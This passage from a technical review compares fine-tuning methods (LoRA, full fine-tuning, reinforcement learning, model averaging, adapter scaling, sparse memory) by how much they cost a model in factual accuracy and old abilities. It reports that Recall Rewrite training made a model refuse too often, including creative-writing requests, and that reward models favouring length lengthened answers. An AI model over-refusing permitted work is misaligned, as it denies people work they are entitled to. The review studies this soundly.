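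Reinforcement learning should introduce even fewer new facts, since the model trains on answers it wrote itself. That may be why removing the KL penalty lowered factual accuracy by only one point in Sun and colleagues' experiments, while a similar penalty made a large difference in Kaplan and colleagues'. Training on self-written answers also makes it less likely that AlpacaFarm's fully fine-tuned model lost factual accuracy because its stored knowledge was disturbed.

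### Learned guessing

Kaplan and colleagues' results with invented places might seem to rule out learned guessing, but they tested only facts that the model knew well. A model that has learned to guess will do most of its guessing about things it doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this more directly by removing unknown claims from the training data. They used Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, both before any instruction training, and 3,468 prompts with responses from Open Assistant, a dataset written by volunteers. Their best method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

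1. A second model, GPT-5 mini, splits each response into separate claims and writes five questions about every claim that requires knowledge.
2. The model that they are going to train answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

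For Qwen, about 79% of the claims that required knowledge counted as known. After training on the original responses, 36.0% of the claims in the model's biographies were supported, compared with 56.2% after training on the rewritten ones. Each biography still had about ten supported claims on average, while the number of unsupported claims fell from about 18 to eight. However, the model now declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with four before. It mostly declined those of less well-known people, so part of the gain comes from answering easier questions.

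In another experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the kind of claims in the training responses. Each of the three training sets in the table had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals to the same prompts. WildHalu is a test with questions about 500 people, places and other things, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page.

| Known claims in training | Supported, WildHalu | Supported, biographies | Biographies refused |
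|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 of 500 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 of 500 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 of 500 |

Although every model was trained on the same number of refusals, only the one trained entirely on known claims refused often. It seems to have learned to refuse when it lacked the knowledge to answer, a pattern missing from the other training sets, whose answers also contained unknown claims. Replacing half the known claims with unknown ones did about as much harm as replacing all of them, which suggests a developer would have to remove unknown claims thoroughly. The result comes from one model and one dataset, and the training answers with no known claims were also somewhat shorter.

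Training with Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse too often. On questions about invented concepts, the trained model recognised 66.3% of the unanswerable ones, up from 43.9%, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average performance on four general tests fell by less than a point.

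Becker and colleagues did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, but there is little reason to expect a low rank to stop a model from learning to guess. Whether to answer and how confidently to begin follow simple patterns throughout the dataset, and Ghosh and colleagues found that adapters with r = 8 learn very well how to begin a response. A low-rank adapter might memorise fewer of the unknown facts and still learn to answer every question in full. The developer has to change the training responses to avoid that.

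Training a model on its own responses isn't enough to ensure factual accuracy. FLAME, a 2024 method, does this for questions that require factual knowledge, assuming that a model will mostly write what it knows. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, 34.0% of the claims in biographies were supported after training with FLAME, slightly fewer than after ordinary training. The model's own responses contained errors, which the training may have reinforced.

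### Rewards for length

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning made biographies longer with every method. Full fine-tuning roughly doubled their length, while LoRA increased it by 80% without a KL penalty and by 41% with one. LoRA thus responded to the same preference for longer answers, and the penalty accounted for part of the difference from full fine-tuning. Higher rewards also coincided with longer answers until about step 100.

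This fits the evidence on LoRA's capacity in reinforcement learning, where even a very small adapter can store the information in the rewards. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, a low-rank adapter can learn to produce longer answers.

Becker and colleagues tested the versions of OLMo 3 released after each stage of its training. On WildHalu, the preference stage raised the number of claims per answer from about 18 to 21, while the share of supported claims fell from 77.9% to 76.6%. The effect is small but in the same direction as Sun and colleagues' result.

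Demonstrations can have the same effect as rewards. Ghosh and colleagues found that models trained on longer responses wrote longer answers. LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples, includes long, expert answers from community forums. Llama-2 models trained on it often began with correct information and then made up more to fill out the answer. When the researchers had GPT-4 shorten the training responses, the model trained on them gave less detailed answers that were more factual and more helpful. A developer using any fine-tuning method can therefore reduce this kind of error by shortening the demonstrations or by changing which answers the reward model scores highly.

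### Factual recall after reinforcement learning

Some forms of post-training improve factual accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared eight instruction-tuned models with reasoning models from the same families. On MedConceptsQA, a set of questions about what medical codes stand for, the instruction-tuned model DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1% right when asked for the answer alone, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8% right.

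The gap shrank when Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to work through the code system step by step, from chapter to group to individual code. DeepSeek-V3 then scored 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1 79.2%. DeepSeek-V3 had therefore stored many of the codes but often failed to produce them when it answered directly. A drop on a factual test may likewise mean that the model still stores a fact but that the fact has become harder to retrieve.

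Released models differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on facts that it could not recall and that probably never appeared in its original training text, then tested it on other facts that were common in such text but that it had also failed to recall. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from zero to 10.1%, and supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it to 0.96%.

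Most of the gain came from training on fresh answers. Training once on a fixed set of the model's own correct answers gave 2.4%, while repeatedly collecting new correct answers from the current model gave 9.6%. This suggests the model had learned a better way of searching its memory. But the test included only facts the model had failed to recall at first, so it could show gains but not losses.

The share of supported claims in OLMo 3's biographies also rose over the later stages of training, from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Again, much of the improvement may come from the model declining when it would have made errors, because refusals rose from nine to 200 and then 229 out of 500. On WildHalu, where the model refused far less often, the share of supported claims hardly changed.

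## Comparisons with other ways to reduce the tax

Even if LoRA forgets less than ordinary full fine-tuning, it could still be a poor choice, because developers have other ways to protect a model's old abilities. They can stop training early, penalise large changes to the model's weights or answers, or partly undo the training afterwards. Some of these methods also work with LoRA.

### Model averaging

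Lin and colleagues made the broadest comparison of such methods for alignment training. They took OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with three billion weights that they had already fine-tuned on conversations, and trained it to be helpful and harmless. Their main method was rejection sampling fine-tuning:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts.
2. A reward model scores the answers, and the researchers keep the best one for each prompt.
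3. They fine-tune the model on the answers they kept.
4. They repeat this for ten rounds in total.

"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" measured the tax with multiple-choice questions on common sense and school subjects, with reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), and with translation from French. As the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling, while common sense scores improved at first and then declined.

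They then compared several ways to limit the damage. Early stopping kept the model from round two, four, six or eight. Weight penalties discouraged movement away from the starting weights θ₀, and knowledge distillation discouraged changes in the output probabilities. LoRA limited the rank of the update. Model averaging left the training alone and afterwards mixed the weights from before and after it:

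$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta$$

All these methods reduced the tax but lost some reward. Model averaging had a better reward-tax frontier than nearly all the others. Lin and colleagues plot the frontiers but don't discuss how LoRA ranked among the remaining methods.

LoRA may also have done worse than it could have. With adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, Lin and colleagues tried ranks from 16 to 512, and only rank 512 gave reasonable alignment. With adapters on the attention matrices as well, rank 16 was enough. Thinking Machines found no need for attention adapters when they tuned the learning rate. Lin and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which is probably too low for LoRA. In separate experiments with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, they used a learning rate ten times as high for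 LoRA as for full fine-tuning. They remark that LoRA may even reach a higher reward with PPO, because full fine-tuning tended to collapse before reaching its best.

Model averaging also did well against two methods OpenAI had tried on InstructGPT. The first was replaying some of the original training text, up to four times as much as the alignment data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, probably because even a large sample of the original text covers few of the abilities the model learned from the full text. The second was a KL penalty during PPO. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting, but averaging gave a much better trade-off.

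Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging with a simplified classifier. Suppose that the models before and after alignment each rely on n features, of which they share n₀, and that each feature misleads with probability p. If the two tasks are similar, averaging the models raises accuracy

$$\text{from } F\bigl((1-p)\sqrt{n}\bigr) \quad\text{to}\quad F\left((1-p)\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{n+n_0}}\right)$$

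where F is an increasing function. If the models share no features, the quantity inside F grows by a factor of about 1.41, because different features seldom mislead at the same time. If they share all their features, averaging gains nothing. It also gains nothing when the tasks have no answers in common.

Different tasks probably need similar features in a model's early layers, such as good representations of words, so averaging should help most there. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the old abilities improved. They then divided the layers into three groups and gave each group its own λ. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.10% to 9.32% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, and slightly improved common sense and translation.

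They recommend 0.2 as a default mixing ratio and report no loss of alignment at that value. By the formula above, 0.2 would keep a fifth of the change from training, so a developer should probably test several values. OpenLLaMA-3B and Zephyr-7B-β date from 2023, and the newer comparisons that include LoRA cover fewer methods and don't involve alignment.

### Scaling a trained adapter

Model averaging also works on a LoRA model, where it is especially simple. Mixing the original matrix with the fine-tuned one gives

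$$(1-\lambda)W_0 + \lambda\left(W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA\right) = W_0 + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

so the developer only has to multiply the adapter by λ. This needs no second copy of the full model, and one training run is enough to test many values of λ. Lowering α before training is different, because A and B can grow during training and make up for it.

A simple calculation shows why scaling might help. Suppose the original weights are best for the old tasks, the trained weights are best for the new task, and each loss rises with the square of the distance from its best point. Then an adapter scaled by λ keeps 1 − (1 − λ)² of the learning and λ² of the forgetting.

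| λ | Learning kept | Forgetting kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |

The last part of the update adds little learning and causes a lot of forgetting, so removing it reduces forgetting much more than learning. Real models won't follow these figures closely, since their losses are not exactly quadratic and test scores don't change in proportion to loss. Kalajdzievski's results also suggest a less favourable trade-off, with forgetting falling in proportion to learning, but he compared adapters of different ranks and training lengths and did not scale them after training.

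Lin and colleagues did not average a LoRA model. In the closest measurement, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled a single intruder dimension in each matrix by 0.7, which reduced forgetting in every case, usually with little loss of accuracy. The calculation above applies equally to full fine-tuning, so it gives no reason to expect a scaled adapter to beat a scaled full update. A fair comparison should therefore scale both.

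### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Methods such as LoRA and weight penalties limit changes to the weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forgetting depends instead on how much the model's behaviour changes. They measure this with the KL divergence between the original model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, averaged over inputs x from the new task τ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

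If they are right, a developer can estimate forgetting during training without testing any of the old abilities.

The idea came from a comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of combinations of settings for each method. Six general tests, including MMLU and HumanEval, measured forgetting. At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning had caused much less forgetting, even without a KL penalty. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting after supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions.

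To find out why, they built a small image network that they could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even one. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activity explained 52% to 55%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

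The researchers also chose, from the correct digit labels, those that would change the network's predictions least. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the divergence deliberately and forgetting changed with it.

Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because the model trains on answers that it already tends to give. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, gives correct answer A 30% of the time, and gives correct answer B 10% of the time. Training that keeps only its correct answers pushes it towards giving A 75% of the time and B 25%. The divergence of this new behaviour from the old is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. A supervised dataset that always demonstrates B pushes the model towards giving only B. The model would then also always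 answer correctly, but the divergence would be much larger, at ln 10, or about 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping a model's own correct answers always gives the smallest such divergence. They also show that reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct behaviour the model can represent, under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof uses the KL divergence with the two models in the opposite order from the version that predicted forgetting best. This hardly matters in the small network, where the reversed version explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

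Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in penalising wrong answers. To separate the two effects, one experiment trained a model on its own correct answers without penalising the wrong ones, and the model forgot about as little as with ordinary reinforcement learning. SimPO, a preference method that penalises bad answers but uses only answers from other sources, led to about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. A developer who wants less forgetting should therefore consider who wrote the training answers. This may also explain why a reasoning model lost far less accuracy in safety training when it had first rewritten the refusals in its own words.

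### Whether rank matters beyond the change in behaviour

If forgetting depends on KL divergence alone, a low rank protects old abilities only by limiting how much the model's behaviour changes. Two models with the same divergence should then forget equally, whatever the rank of their updates. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this with LoRA, and all their training methods produced full-rank updates.

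Some results with LoRA fit the idea. Kalajdzievski found the same tradeoff between learning and forgetting for adapters of every rank. Steele reports nearly identical forgetting for ranks from 1 to 32 when successive tasks push the weights in very different directions. The gradients in his experiments had an effective rank of about one whatever rank he set, so the additional capacity went mostly unused. On real benchmarks, forgetting still varied between ranks, with a standard deviation of 10% to 19% of the average. Neither measured KL divergence on the new task.

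KL divergence on the new task less easily explains Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with invented places. Learning new facts caused far more forgetting of old ones when the invented places had realistic names than when they had random identifiers. In both cases the model learned answers it had not known, so its behaviour on the new task must have changed by a broadly similar amount. The names differed in how closely they resembled old ones, which the divergence does not capture. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure the divergence in these runs, but it would have to differ enormously between the two cases to account for the result.

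Experiments with KL penalties also give mixed support to the idea that the divergence determines forgetting. If it did, penalising it directly should give one of the best trade-offs available, but Lin and colleagues found averaging much better. However, their PPO runs were unstable and collapsed when the penalty was very weak, so the penalty may have looked worse than it should. When Sun and colleagues removed the penalty in their experiments with LoRA, the divergence increased greatly but factual accuracy barely fell.

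KL divergence is a useful warning sign of forgetting, especially when a developer compares runs on the same data, but it probably isn't the only cause. To test this directly, researchers could train adapters of several ranks alongside full fine-tuning and plot forgetting against divergence for all of them. If the ranks fell on separate curves, rank would affect forgetting even at the same divergence.

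### Reinforcement learning and sparse updates

Another explanation for the mildness of reinforcement learning is that it leaves most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this happens even when training can update every weight. Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, reports that reinforcement learning changes 5% to 30% of weights, compared with 85% to 95% for supervised fine-tuning. His preprint gets the full names of several common algorithms wrong, so its exact figures warrant some caution.

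Reinforcement learning restricts updates in quite a different way from LoRA. A LoRA update can change every entry of a matrix while using only a few directions, whereas the updates that Balashov describes change few entries but have an average rank over 99% of the maximum. An update can have both properties. For example, a large matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the highest possible rank, though almost all its entries are zero.

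The sparsity may also come from rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a low-precision 16-bit format. In this format, a weight just above 1 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so updates that are too small are rounded away. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the models performed identically and the sparsity vanished. The sparsity therefore seems to be evidence that reinforcement learning makes small changes, not that it selects a few important weights. This gives little support to the idea that sparsity itself protects old abilities.

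### Versions of LoRA designed to forget less

Ordinary LoRA limits the number of directions in an update without regard to which ones old abilities use. Several newer versions try to choose them. One, called LaLoRA, comes from *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*. Before training, the developer runs the model on text that resembles its original training data and estimates how sensitive the loss is to each adapter parameter. Training then minimises

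$$L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{i,0})^2$$

where θᵢ is an adapter parameter, θᵢ,₀ its starting value and hᵢ its estimated sensitivity. Parameters with a high sensitivity stay close to where they began, and the others can move freely. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Because B starts at zero, small changes to A have no effect at first. In the simplest version of the penalty, the estimated sensitivity of every parameter in A is therefore zero, so the penalty applies only to B. More elaborate versions also account for how parameters interact.

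In tests on a Llama model trained for mathematics, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* reports a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than for methods that choose parameters by their activity or by the singular vectors of the original weights. Changing the penalty strength shifted the balance between the two, and a small amount of substitute text was enough to estimate the sensitivities. Adjusting the penalty therefore gives a developer more direct control over forgetting than adjusting the rank. But the method protects only what the substitute text represents, a weakness it shares with replay.

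In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) change the starting point of LoRA instead. They split the original matrix into its singular directions, build A and B from r of them, and freeze the rest. Two earlier methods also do this. PiSSA trains the strongest directions so that it learns quickly, while MiLoRA trains the weakest, on the theory that old abilities depend on them least.

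Quercia and colleagues trained 32 of the 768 directions in each matrix of an image classifier, testing seven starting points. They moved the model from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, to Caltech101, a smaller one. Accuracy on the new images levelled off at a similar maximum for all seven starting points, but forgetting was greatest at the two ends of the range and lower in the middle.

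The result for the weakest directions is surprising, because deleting them from the original model did the least harm. The explanation is that A and B rotate away from their starting directions during training, which can alter the effect of directions that the developer meant to freeze. Choosing a safe starting direction therefore doesn't guarantee a safe update. Training the strongest or weakest directions changed the single strongest direction more than training the middle ones did.

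They also recommend intermediate directions for language models, after tests on mathematics, code and common sense. But their detailed analysis of the U-shape is of the image model, so a developer would still have to find the best part of the range for a particular language model.

Researchers continue to propose such variants, including *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) and *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026). He et al. found that well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most earlier variants on learning, so any new variant needs a comparison with plain LoRA at several learning rates. Plain LoRA with a scaled adapter would also be a useful baseline, because scaling takes almost no compute.

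### Sparse memory fine-tuning

A more radical approach is to give the model a separate memory and train only small parts of it. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a memory of a million entries replaced one feed-forward layer. For each token, the model looks up a few dozen entries and combines them. To teach it something new, the researchers update only the entries that the new text uses unusually often. They score entry i by

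$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\;\log\frac{N+1}{n(i)+1}$$

where c(i) is how often the current batch uses the entry, N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and n(i) is how many of those batches use it. An entry that nearly all text relies on scores close to zero and stays frozen.

They taught the model 1,000 facts one after another and tested it on other factual questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory. The LoRA runs covered ranks of 32, 128 and 256, several values of α and three learning rates, with adapters either on the attention matrices alone or on all linear layers. Sparse memory learned more and forgot less than LoRA across all these settings, with forgetting measured on HellaSwag.

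This fits Kaplan and colleagues' explanation of why new facts damage old ones. If the damage comes from overlap in the memory that different facts use, choosing entries with little overlap addresses the cause, while limiting rank does not. Training on one fact at a time is an especially hard test for LoRA and full fine-tuning. When the model learned from varied passages instead, both methods learned as much as sparse memory but still forgot more.

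The main practical drawback is that the model needs a memory layer. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues built theirs in before the original training, but Gupta, Shah and colleagues added memory layers to an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026). They first trained the new layers on 50,000 general responses, then taught the model to answer medical exam questions. The table shows accuracy on those questions, perplexity on encyclopedia text (lower is better) and accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

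| Method | Medical exam | Perplexity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |
| LoRA, r = 16 | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |

LoRA learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less on both measures. Sparse memory added alongside the original feed-forward layers forgot almost nothing, but its gain on the medical questions was only about half as large. Replacing those layers with memory caused considerable forgetting and a gain of about one point.

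These results give only one point on each method's frontier, so they don't show that sparse memory is better when both methods learn the same amount. According to the simple calculation for scaled adapters, multiplying the LoRA update by about 0.32 would keep a gain of 2.5 points on the medical exam and lose about 0.7 points of general knowledge, which is close to the sparse memory result. Gupta and colleagues did not test this scaling, and they used one learning rate per method.

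Neither experiment concerns alignment. A fact applies to a few questions, so it makes sense to store it in a few memory entries. Refusing harmful requests or answering politely affects a much wider range of inputs, and may involve entries that the model uses all the time for ordinary text.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Length of training | Reduces both tax and reward in tests by Lin and colleagues |
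| Weight penalties | Distance from the original weights | Same result; weight change also predicts forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' small network |
| LoRA | Rank of the update | Reduces both tax and reward in alignment training, with a learning rate that was probably too low |
| Distillation or KL penalty | Change in the model's outputs | Both reduce the tax; the KL penalty has a worse trade-off than averaging |
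| Replay of original text | Loss of whatever that text covers | Better than averaging on reading, worse on common sense and translation |
| Model averaging | Size of the finished update | Best overall frontier in alignment training, on models from 2023 |
| Scaling an adapter | Size and rank of the update | Same formula as averaging; direct evidence only for scaling single directions |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers | Change in behaviour, indirectly | Less forgetting than supervised training at equal learning, on models with three billion weights |
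| LaLoRA | Changes to parameters that old data depend on | Better frontier than some other LoRA variants, on mathematics |
| LoRA from intermediate directions | Starting direction of the update | Less forgetting than starting from either extreme, shown in most detail for images |
| Sparse memory | Which memory entries change | Much less forgetting than LoRA when learning facts; no test on alignment |
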